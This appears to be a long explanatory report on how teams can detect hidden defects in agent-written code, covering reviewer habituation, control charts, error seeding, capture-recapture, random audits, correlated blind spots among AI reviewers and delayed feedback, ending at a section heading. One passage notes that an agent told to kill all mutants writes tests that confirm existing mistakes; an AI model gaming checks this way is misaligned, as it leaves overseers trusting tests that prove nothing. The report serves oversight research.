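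Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, completed more than half of the tasks without breaking any. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use because the agents weren't allowed to run the tests. The score also can't show whether an agent's early choices made its later work harder, since the project starts from human code and Chen and colleagues didn't run the later rounds on any other version of the code.

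The agent also gets only the code changes from the 233 days, without the users, traffic or calendar dates that might have exposed a fault in that time. A sequential test can reveal a hidden defect early only if a later task happens to exercise it. If the parking app's next task were to add weekly passes, the 24-hour rule would fail only if the new tests included the day the clocks go back.

The sequences of work in these tests are also short. Agents built on two to eight stages of work in most of them, and on at most 20 rounds in SWE-CI, while Lopopolo's team at OpenAI merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. A short test will understate the harm from earlier mistakes if that harm compounds, but a test with no clean-up will overstate it for teams like Lopopolo's, which have agents clean up the code every day.

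Paired tests isolate causes well. In studies of merged code, it is hard to separate the effect of an agent's work from the effects of which projects chose the agent and who happened to look for faults. Paired tests avoid both problems because the same agent attempts the same task on two versions of the code, and both attempts are checked with the same tests. They are therefore useful for choosing between two agents, or for checking whether a new instruction leaves better code behind, though they are a poor way to estimate how many defects will surface next year.

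A team could run Pan and colleagues' comparison on its own repository. It would replay a few dozen past changes, let the agent build on the agent's own versions of them, and withhold from the agent the tests the team wrote after real failures. Those tests cover faults the developers missed the first time.

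## What are the signs that reviewers have stopped looking?

Reviewers who stop looking approve more changes, comment on fewer of them and spend less time reading. A team can measure all of this within weeks, long before any missed defect causes a failure. But reviewers also approve more and comment less when the code gets better, so a team can't tell from these measures alone that review has got worse.

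### The traces that review leaves

| Measure | Warning sign | Other possible cause | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (share of reviews that approve the change) | rises | better code, or fewer rounds of review | raise problems in chat, off the record, to keep the rate low or high as needed |
| Change requests per review | falls | better code | request trivial changes |
| Comments per review | falls | cleaner code, or more discussion in person | post automated or empty comments |
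| Active reading time | falls | simpler changes, or more familiar code | leave the change open on screen |
| Lines reviewed per hour | rises | repetitive edits or generated files | wait before approving |
| No-review rate | rises | people read changes without leaving a record | approve without reading |
| Self-merges (authors merging their own changes) | rises | authors merge only after someone else approves | have a colleague merge the change unread |

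Active reading time comes closest to measuring attention. When Meta (2022) tried to speed up code review, it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change, because its engineers worried that people would start approving changes without reading them. The time from opening a PR to approving it is easier to record, but it includes time spent waiting.

Reading speed can reveal a superficial review even when the total time looks reasonable. Herrington's *The Math Doesn't Work* describes a team that spent an average of 15 minutes reviewing PRs of under 200 lines and 20 minutes reviewing those of over 1,000. Even if reviewers read for the whole 20 minutes, they read the large PRs at about 3,000 lines an hour or more. McIntosh and colleagues counted any review faster than 200 lines an hour as hasty.

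Approval rates are easy to misread because they count reviews, not PRs. If a reviewer leaves two rounds of comments on a PR and then approves it, the approval rate for that PR is 33%. If the next PR needs only one round, its rate is 50%, even though the reviewer was just as careful.

### Four hundred reviewers of agent code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review agent code less closely as they gain experience with it. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent PRs in popular GitHub projects. It compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest, using 11,429 reviews written over about seven months, ending in July 2025.

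| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without approving or requesting changes. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines, fell by 22%. Approval rose less when measured between the two halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% less.

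The median time from opening a PR to a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have good reason to trust the agents, having seen them do good work. They may have had too much to review, so PRs waited longer and then got a quick approval. Or they may have become habituated, approving by reflex after many uneventful reviews. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload.

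### Trust, workload or habituation?

The comparison with human PRs shows that reviewers didn't become more lenient toward all code. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human PRs from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agent PRs less often than human ones (30.7% against 37.8%). By June the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, and the agent rate was about ten points higher. This difference is also evidence against workload as the only cause, because a backlog should make reviewers rush human PRs too. The comparison doesn't separate trust from habituation, since either could affect reviews of agent code alone.

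The median size of agent PRs stayed about the same, so reviewers weren't approving more just because the changes got smaller. But two 60-line changes can differ greatly in difficulty and quality.

If the agents had improved, approval should have risen with the date, whereas habituation should make it rise with each reviewer's experience. Yu and colleagues included both variables in a regression for each reviewer and found that experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and the median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, which is very few for separating the two effects.

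Experience can also improve the code, because a developer who has used an agent for a few months may write clearer instructions and choose more suitable tasks. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who invoked the agent was often the only person to examine its PR. With experience, such a developer would approve more agent PRs, but no more human PRs, even if they reviewed as carefully as before.

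The researchers' main evidence for habituation is the fall in comments. They reason that people who had come to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most (a correlation of −0.56). But the number of comments depends on how many problems people find to mention, so it could also fall because the code improved. Approval rates and comment counts also overlap, because a reviewer can approve a change without writing anything, while a review that neither approves nor rejects it usually consists of comments.

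Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure whether the agents' code improved, and all four main agents received updates in 2025. If the code did improve, less scrutiny may have been rational. Suppose 10 in 100 agent PRs contain a defect and reviewers catch 60% of those defective PRs, so 4 get through. If the agent improves until only 6 in 100 contain a defect, reviewers could catch a third of them and still let 4 through, while saving a lot of time.

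The study is therefore good evidence that people left fewer visible traces of review on agent code as they gained experience, but not that they let more defects through. It also doesn't contradict the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that the share of agent PRs merged without human review fell sharply by early 2026. A project can review more of its PRs while reviewing each one less thoroughly, although Agarwal and colleagues describe the two trends as opposites.

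### Why people stop checking a machine that usually works

Researchers who study cockpits call this automation complacency. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They steered a target with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of position. When the computer missed a fault, participants had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. The researchers told them that the computer was imperfect, but asked them to focus on steering and pumping fuel.

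The gauges developed 16 faults in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

Both groups did about equally well in the first block. In each of the other 11 blocks, people with the inconsistent computer caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. People with the consistent computer kept missing many. When the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, this group improved but never caught up with the other.

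Among people with a consistent computer, those whose computer missed seven faults per block did not do significantly better or worse than those whose computer missed two. If their trust had depended on how well the computer worked, people with the worse computer should have watched it more closely. This makes habituation a plausible explanation for what reviewers do, although the groups could have been too small to show a real difference.

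*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports that people caught the computer's misses very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. Workload and habituation may therefore be parts of one process, in which people stop checking a consistent machine once something else needs their attention. Setting aside time for review might help more than telling people to be careful. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

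*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes complacency from the decline in vigilance that occurs when people watch for rare events over a long period. A team could look for both in its own review records. If vigilance is declining, the tenth review of the day should get fewer comments than the first. If reviewers are becoming complacent, comments should decline over weeks, even in the first review of the day.

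None of these experiments involved code, where finding a defect can take more thought than noticing that a needle has moved. A reviewer paying full attention could still miss that a 24-hour rule will fail when the clocks change.

### What happened as the volume of code grew

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* has the clearest company data on review depth, covering 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of PRs rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many PRs.

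| Share of PRs with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three PRs a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Among PRs that a person reviewed, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%. Workload looks like a more likely cause than habituation to AI, because AI-labelled PRs were about as likely to get a human review as other PRs of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments.

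At the company, the time from first commit to merge for the slowest tenth of PRs peaked at about 66 hours in 2025, then fell because more PRs merged without a human comment. This made review times look better than they were. Among PRs that did receive a human comment, the slowest tenth still took around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume.

Reverts didn't increase as a share of PRs, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against an increase in latent defects.

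Comments have also become sparser in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compared early 2024 with the second quarter of 2026 at 224 organisations. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on PRs with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Longer PRs could explain part of the drop, since the rate halves when a PR doubles in length but gets the same number of comments. But if reviewers spend the same time on a longer PR, they still pay less attention to each line.

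Faros found that as teams used AI more, comments per PR rose by 25% and the median time in review by 441.5%, which seem to show more reviewing. However, Faros doesn't separate human comments from those of AI reviewers, which had gone from reviewing no PRs to reviewing 25% of them. Its review times come from software that tracks which stage a task is in, so they don't measure how long people spent reading the code.

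### Can people review code if they no longer write it?

No published study appears to have tested whether experienced developers become worse at reviewing code after they stop writing it. The nearest evidence is from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which *Comprehension Audits* summarises. Developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library were worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they weren't significantly faster. This is good evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring the skills that review requires. Losing a skill after 15 years of practice may be a different and much slower process.

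Agarwal and colleagues used thousands of blog posts and Reddit threads to build a theory of how agents affect review. In their theory, reviewing skill depends partly on coding skill, which fades when people write less code. Superficial reviews speed up the loss because reviewers learn less from them and understand less of the codebase the next time. One developer asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" Others argued that reading agents' PRs closely trains people to spot subtle bugs. The theory is based on what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as a set of claims to test.

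If both sides are right, developers who stop writing code but read it closely should keep more of their skill than those who do neither. A company could test this by randomly assigning some developers to write code by hand one day a week, then giving everyone the same faulty changes to review every few months.

*Comprehension Audits* proposes a more direct check on understanding for leading AI companies. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour without AI help. If they can't, the company pauses development of that work until they can. The audit would work even where nobody reviews individual changes, but it wouldn't measure whether the code is correct.

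### Turning the traces into an alarm

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, shows when a measure has changed more than it ordinarily varies. For code review, a reasonable measure is the number of reviews in which a person commented on the code.

The team first has to exclude automated comments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that AI agents wrote 71.6% of the 39,122 review comments on agent PRs. People wrote the rest, but more than a third of their comments were instructions to agents or other automated tools. The other human comments made up only 18% of the total, and they included replies such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

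Each reviewer needs a separate baseline, adjusted for the changes they receive. Kraishan found that people reviewed Copilot's PRs an average of 3.6 times each, while Codex's and Devin's typically got one or two quick reviews. A reviewer who moved from Copilot's PRs to Codex's could suddenly seem less attentive. The baseline also needs to account for risk. According to DX's *What are code reviews even for*, Meta's RADAR system has automatically reviewed and landed more than 331,000 low- and medium-risk changes. When a company removes such changes from the queue, the remaining ones should draw more comments, which could hide a decline in attention.

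Here is an invented baseline for one reviewer, applied to a month with 80 reviews.

| Type of change | Reviews this month | Usual share with a comment | Expected number with a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, low risk | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Large, low risk | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Small, high risk | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Large, high risk | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Total | 80 | | 28 |

We can calculate the normal variation by multiplying the number of reviews in each row by the usual share and by one minus that share. The four results add up to 15.8, and the square root of that, about 4, is the standard deviation. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations from the expected value, which here means 16 or fewer reviews with a comment.

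That rule works for a sudden collapse but is slow to detect a gradual decline. If the reviewer got the same mix of changes every month but permanently started commenting on a quarter fewer of them, the rule would take almost nine months on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small shortfalls. Each month, the team calculates how many standard deviations the count is below the expected value, subtracts 0.5 to allow for chance, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes 4.

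| Month | Reviews with a comment | Shortfall in standard deviations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 27 | 0.25 | 0 |
| February | 23 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| March | 20 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| April | 21 | 1.75 | 3.50 |
| May | 19 | 2.25 | 5.25 (alarm) |

No single month triggers the first rule, but the running total passes 4 in May. On average, this chart would take about four months to detect a permanent 25% drop. With 30 reviewers, it would produce roughly one false alarm a year.

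The calculation assumes that reviews are independent, but they often aren't, because one difficult PR can go through five rounds. Estimating the standard deviation from past variation in the reviewer's own counts is safer. The baseline also has to come from a period when the reviewer was reading carefully, or skimming will look normal on the chart. Many reviewers will have too few reviews for a chart of their own. With 17 reviews a month, of which 35% usually have a comment, the three-deviation rule would raise an alarm only if none had one, so a small team should combine its reviewers' counts in one chart.

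Yu and colleagues also suggest checking long runs of approvals. How long a run should be before it prompts a check depends on the reviewer. For example, someone who correctly approves 90% of changes has a 12% chance of approving any given 20 in a row.

After an alarm, the team should recheck the code before blaming the reviewer. A colleague could blindly audit a random sample of the changes approved before and after the decline. If the later changes contain no more missed faults than the earlier ones, the reviewer probably had good reason to comment less, and the team can lower the baseline. If they contain more, the team can reduce the reviewer's workload or rotate reviewers, and check the other changes approved since the decline began. Planting known defects would test the reviewer's attention more directly.

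If managers use the chart to rate people, reviewers will soon learn to leave one harmless comment on every change. Active reading time is a useful cross-check, but a reviewer can inflate that too by leaving a change open without reading it. Rereading approved changes is harder to game because it measures what the reviewer missed.

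## How can defects nobody has found be counted?

A team can estimate how many defects remain hidden if it knows what share of all defects its search catches. If a search that catches 40% of defects finds 20, the total is about 50, and about 30 remain hidden. Error seeding estimates that share by planting known defects and counting how many the search finds, while capture-recapture estimates it by comparing what separate reviewers find. A team can instead try to miss as few defects as possible, either by auditing a random sample of changes or by searching a whole codebase intensively.

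### Planting known defects

H. D. Mills of IBM proposed error seeding in the early 1970s. It works like this:

1. Someone plants 20 known defects in a program.
2. Reviewers and tools that have no information about the planted defects check the program as usual. They find 8 of the planted defects and 30 real ones.
3. They caught 8 of 20 planted defects, so their detection rate is 40%.
4. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the 30 real defects are also 40% of the total. There are about 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75 real defects, and 45 remain.

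Planting 20 defects gives only a rough estimate. Finding 8 of them is consistent with a true detection rate of about 19% to 64%, which would mean between 47 and 157 real defects.

The assumption in step 4 is a bigger problem. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that, in software engineers' experience, seeding has given good estimates of the easy errors left in a program but poor estimates of the difficult ones, because people tend to plant faults that are simple to define and manage. If the reviewers in the example catch 40% of planted defects but only 20% of real ones, 120 real defects remain instead of 45.

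A team can make its planted defects more realistic by reusing its own past mistakes. Replaying the original change that introduced a bug, with all its unrelated edits, is better than undoing the bug fix, which produces a change containing only the lines that matter. Even then, planting faults in real projects is difficult. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) describes a pilot attempt to plant faults in twenty pairs of competing changes from public repositories, but none of the pairs produced a usable measurement.

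### Mutation testing

Mutation testing automates seeding to check a program's tests. A tool creates thousands of slightly altered copies of the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, which was about 89% in the study by Sohn and colleagues.

*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the number of surviving mutants closely tracks the number of defects left in a program. The argument depends on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests good enough to catch small faults also catch most complex ones. Even if the hypothesis holds, the paper claims only an ordinal measure, which can be used to rank two programs but not to count the defects in either.

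Tests can earn a good mutation score and still miss the fault in the parking app. A tool might change "at least 24 hours" to "more than 24 hours", and a test with a customer who paid exactly 24 hours ago would kill that mutant. But the tests could kill every mutant of the line without simulating a 25-hour day, because the fault is in the rule itself. An agent told to kill all the mutants will write tests that confirm what the code does now, including its mistakes.

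### Planted threats at airports

Airports have tested security screeners with fake threats for many years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious and learn at once whether the threat was fake. The system measures their performance and also gives them more to find, which matters because people are worse at noticing things they rarely see.

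*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items, so planted images are a useful measure. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for planted images, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images probably catches fewer than 90% of real threats.

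Part of the reason may be that some fakes look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged about a third unrealistic. Some showed a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or lying on top of a small purse where no one would hide it. A planted bug can also stand out if its style doesn't match the code around it.

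Comparing individual reviewers takes many planted defects. In the airport data, Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a score reliable enough for a first indication, but that decisions with consequences for the screener required more. If a software team planted a defect in 3% of changes, a reviewer would have to read more than 3,000 changes to encounter 100 of them. Most teams should therefore use seeding to measure the whole review process, not to rank people.

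At the airport, the machine removes the fake image after the screener responds, and the screener checks the same bag again without it. A software team can copy this procedure:

- Plant the defect in a copy of the change, on a branch that the merge system refuses to accept.
- Have someone outside the review keep a list of every planted defect.
- Reveal the defect as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, then ask for a review of the original change.
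- Block any release that contains code from the list.

The team should also hide the copies from its coding agents, which might otherwise reuse the faulty code. Reviewers can know about the programme, as the screeners did, but not which changes contain a planted defect.

### Comparing what two reviewers find

Capture-recapture needs no planted defects. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For code, two reviewers check the same changes without talking to each other. Suppose the first finds 20 defects, the second finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 20, or 30%. If that reviewer finds 30% of all defects, the 15 on the second list are 30% of the total:

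20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Together, the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different defects, so about 21 remain unseen.

With so few shared defects, one more or one fewer changes the estimate considerably. Seven would give 43, and five would give 60. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, analyses a modified formula that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 21 × 16 ÷ 7 − 1 = 47. It also works when the lists share no defects, whereas the simple formula would divide by zero.

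The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same defects. Suppose a program has 100 defects. Fifty are fairly easy to find, and each reviewer independently catches 60% of them. Neither reviewer notices the other fifty. Each finds 30 defects, with 18 in common, so the formula gives 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50, which is the number of easy defects alone.

The estimate will instead be too high if the two reviewers look for different kinds of defects, a case the 1977 report describes. For example, if one looks mainly for security problems and the other for slow code, their lists will hardly overlap.

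Researchers began applying capture-recapture to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues ran one of the first tests against a known number of defects. Software professionals at NASA had each searched requirements documents, including a 16-page parking garage specification with 27 known defects. The researchers combined the individual defect lists into simulated inspections of different sizes and compared the estimates from six estimators with the true totals.

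The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was accurate enough to use, and with three, the best one had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five, the estimators that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also reports underestimation and proposes correcting it with a factor based on past experience.

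For four inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which uses the number of defects that only one person found. If there are many of these, there are probably others that nobody found. In its simplest form, the estimate for k reviewers is:

defects found + defects found by only one reviewer × (k − 1) ÷ k

If four reviewers find 30 different defects, 12 of them found by only one reviewer each, the estimated total is 30 + 12 × 3/4 = 39. Four independent reviews of every change would be too expensive for a team that no longer does even one, but the team could afford them for a small sample. It could also use AI reviewers, if they were independent enough.

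### Do AI reviewers miss the same defects?

AI reviewers are not independent enough for the simple formula, even when they come from different companies. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6. A new session of Claude found 56 of the errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. Capture-recapture would put the total at 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102. The two models found 85 different errors between them, so the estimate would leave 17 still to find, when the true number was 65.

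This is a small study by one author. Only a third of the pieces were code, and an automatic matcher determined which errors each review had found, with nobody checking its results by hand. But the result is what one would expect if some errors are hard for both models.

Claude and GPT together still found 85 of the errors, compared with 64 for two separate Claude reviews. But they did not find significantly more than two GPT reviews did, so the improvement may have come from GPT being a better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models.

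Other evidence also suggests that strong models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded another, it gave credit for wrong answers it would have chosen itself. The questions weren't about code, and the models are now old.

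Newer models show the same pattern in code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 vulnerabilities in projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models were given the change that introduced each flaw and had to explain what was wrong. The best found 78.1%, and the top four each found about three-quarters. If those four had missed flaws independently, only about one of the 265 would have escaped them all, but all eight models missed 23.

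In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it incorrectly. A team that counts any comment near a defect as a detection will overestimate how many defects its AI reviewer finds, and its capture-recapture estimate will be wrong because defects are matched incorrectly across the lists.

The results of a review also depend on which model reviews which. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and correct each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude's corrections raised the share of GPT's solutions that passed hidden tests from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT's corrections lowered the share for Claude's solutions from 91.4% to 82.8%, fixing 3 solutions and breaking 13. When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 3. An auditor that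 might be weaker than the model that wrote the code should therefore report problems without changing the code.

One model can audit another's code, then, but an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is sound. The team needs to know what share of defects the auditor detects, and published detection rates vary too much to rely on. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CRBugBench from bugs that people had found and fixed. In public projects, the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs found before the merge and 64.2% of those found afterwards. The reviewers did much worse on a large company's private code, where understanding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the strongest systems caught only about a third of a different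 set of known defects.

Both benchmarks contain only defects that somebody eventually found. The lower detection rate for bugs that escaped human review suggests that AI reviewers would do worse still on defects that nobody has found yet. But AI reviewers are improving fast. The best overall detection rate on CRBugBench rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months of 2026, so a team has to measure its reviewer again whenever the model changes.

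### Auditing a random sample

A random audit measures the share of merged changes that contain a defect. The team picks a random sample of the changes it merged in a period, and skilled reviewers examine each one closely. They might run the code, write new tests, and question assumptions, such as that every day has 24 hours.

Suppose reviewers audit 300 changes and find no defects. The true defect rate could still be above zero. If 1% of all changes were defective, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so 1% is the upper 95% confidence limit. When reviewers find no defects in n changes, the limit is about 3/n.

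The limit depends on the number of changes audited and hardly at all on the number merged, if the sample is a small part of the total. An audit of 300 changes is as informative for a team that merged 30,000 as for one that merged 5,000. But a 1% defect rate across 30,000 changes would still mean 300 defective ones, and any of them could be as serious as charging every customer twice.

The sample has to be random. If auditors choose changes that look suspicious, they'll find more defects per hour, but the defect rate in those changes won't apply to the rest of the code.

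The calculation also assumes that auditors find every defect in the changes they examine. If they catch only half the defective changes, the limit doubles to 2%. With an AI auditor that detects 64.2% of defective changes, the limit would be about 1.6%, and with one that detects a third, it would be 3%. A team can estimate this detection rate by planting defects in the sample or by having two people audit each change. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that recording which defects both inspectors found should give a more precise estimate than their separate totals.

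AI auditors also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models frequently judge correct code to be wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are defective, and an AI auditor flags 13 of them along with 10% of the sound changes. Only 13 of the 111 flagged changes, or about 12%, will be defective. Somebody has to confirm each report before counting it as a defect, ideally with a test that fails because of the defect.

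If examining a change closely takes an hour, one person will need nearly eight weeks to audit 300 changes. A sample of that size is large enough to find out whether the defect rate is alarming, but too small to track small improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, a team would have to audit about 2,300 changes before the fall and 2,300 after it.

### Searching old code intensively

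In an intensive search, the team runs fuzzers, AI bug finders and new tests on code that has been in use for months, to find old faults before users run into them. This can reveal many faults that ordinary checks missed. Keller and colleagues cite a study of SAGE, a Microsoft fuzzer that ran as the last step of bug checking for Windows 7 and found a third of all the bugs discovered.

The vulnerability benchmark by Yang, Yang and colleagues suggests how many flaws AI could now find in old code. The researchers gave eight models 265 old code changes that contained flaws. Projects had merged nearly all of these changes before anyone reported the flaws. At least one model correctly explained the flaw in 242 of them (91%). A real search would be harder, because it would have to pick out the few dangerous changes from thousands of harmless ones. Some models may also have learned about the published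 flaws in training.

More computing power improves detection, but not always in proportion to its cost. On CRBugBench, a prompt encouraging the reviewer to explore the code further improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. On the vulnerability benchmark, Anthropic's specialised security software raised detection by 7.7 percentage points, while OpenAI's lowered it by 8.3 points, mostly because it reported nothing.

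After a search for defects, the team still has to estimate how many it missed. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* suggests borrowing the statistics that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. One formula, by the statistician Anne Chao, uses the number of defects found in only one search and the number found in exactly two. Suppose ten separate searches find 40 different defects, 20 of them in only one search and 10 in exactly two. The formula adds 20² ÷ (2 × 10) = 20 unseen defects, for a total of 60. This total is better read as a minimum, since it can't account for defects that none of the tools could detect. Briand and colleagues found that Chao's estimators occasionally gave wildly high figures when there were few inspectors.

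Intensive search could also compare agent-written and human-written code more fairly than bug reports do, because both would get the same scrutiny. The team would take changes of similar age, size and purpose from the same project, hide who wrote them, and search each with the same amount of computing power. People who weren't told who wrote the code would check whether the reported defects were real. The search should include models from several companies, in case a model misses the kinds of mistake it makes. The team should also plant the same defects in both groups to check that the tools detect them equally well.

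### Choosing a method

| Method | Main cost | Likely error in the estimate | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error seeding | creating realistic defects and keeping them out of releases | too low if planted defects are easier to find | days |
| Capture-recapture | at least four independent reviews of the same code | too low if reviewers share blind spots, too high if they specialise | days |
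| Random audit | hundreds of close examinations | too low if auditors miss defects | weeks |
| Intensive search | computing power and confirming reports | too low, because it omits what the tools can't detect | days to months |

All four methods can estimate the number of latent defects before they cause failures. The estimates are usually too low, so they are more useful as warnings than as reassurance.

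For a team that merges most agent code unread, a random audit with planted defects is the best place to start. The audit samples ordinary changes, and the planted defects show how much the auditors miss. Suppose the auditors find defects in 6 of 300 changes and catch 15 of 20 planted defects. Their detection rate is 75%, so about 8 of the 300 changes, or 2.7%, were probably defective. If the team merged 10,000 changes in that period, roughly 270 of them contain a defect, including the 6 the auditors found.

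## What does delayed feedback do to estimates of an agent's reliability?

Delayed feedback makes an agent look more reliable than it is, and it can make the worse of two agents look like the better one. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes on the same day and 50 of them contain a defect. If each hidden defect has the same chance of discovery every day and the median latency is 300 days, the share discovered after t days is:

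1 − 2^(−t/300)

The team will know about 3 of the 50 defects after 30 days, 9 after 90 days and 28 after a year. On day 30, its records will show defects in 0.3% of the changes, when the true figure is 5%.

Delayed feedback makes each agent's recorded defect count too low, by a proportion that depends on how long defects stay hidden. That time can differ between agents and between ways of working, so a ranking of agents based on these counts can be wrong. A team could still use the counts to rank agents if they were all too low by the same proportion.

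### How unread code can look safer

Two hypothetical teams each merge 1,000 changes. One reviews its changes and lets 25 defects through, with a median latency of 100 days. The other reviews nothing and lets 50 through, with a median latency of 300 days. The defect counts and latencies are assumptions, since no study has measured them for agent code.

| Days since merge | Known defects, reviewed code | Known defects, unreviewed code | Hidden defects, reviewed code | Hidden defects, unreviewed code |
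|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 46.7 |
| 90 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 13.4 | 40.6 |
| 208 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 5.9 | 30.9 |
| 365 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 2.0 | 21.5 |

For almost seven months, the unreviewed code has the better record, although it started with twice as many defects.

The difference in latency causes this result. In the first weeks, the number of discoveries is roughly proportional to the number of defects divided by the median latency. This ratio is 0.25 for the reviewed code (25 ÷ 100) and 0.17 for the unreviewed code (50 ÷ 300). Unreviewed code looks better at first whenever skipping review increases latency by a larger factor than it increases defects, and here it triples latency but only doubles defects. With a median of 200 days instead of 300, the unreviewed code would look slightly worse from the start. With 250 days it would look better for about four months, and with 400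 days for almost a year.

Nobody knows whether skipping review lengthens latency this much. It might, if people recognise faults more slowly in code they have never read. It could also shorten latency, because reviewers may remove the obvious defects and leave ones that are harder to find than the average defect in unread code. A team's early figures may rank reviewed and unreviewed code correctly, but they can't establish which is better.

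Collecting more data of the same age doesn't help. With 1,000 changes in each group, the difference between 3.3 and 4.7 could easily be due to chance. With 30,000 in each, the expected counts are 100 and 141, and the difference is statistically significant in favour of the worse code.

### Fast growth, short-lived agents and misplaced blame

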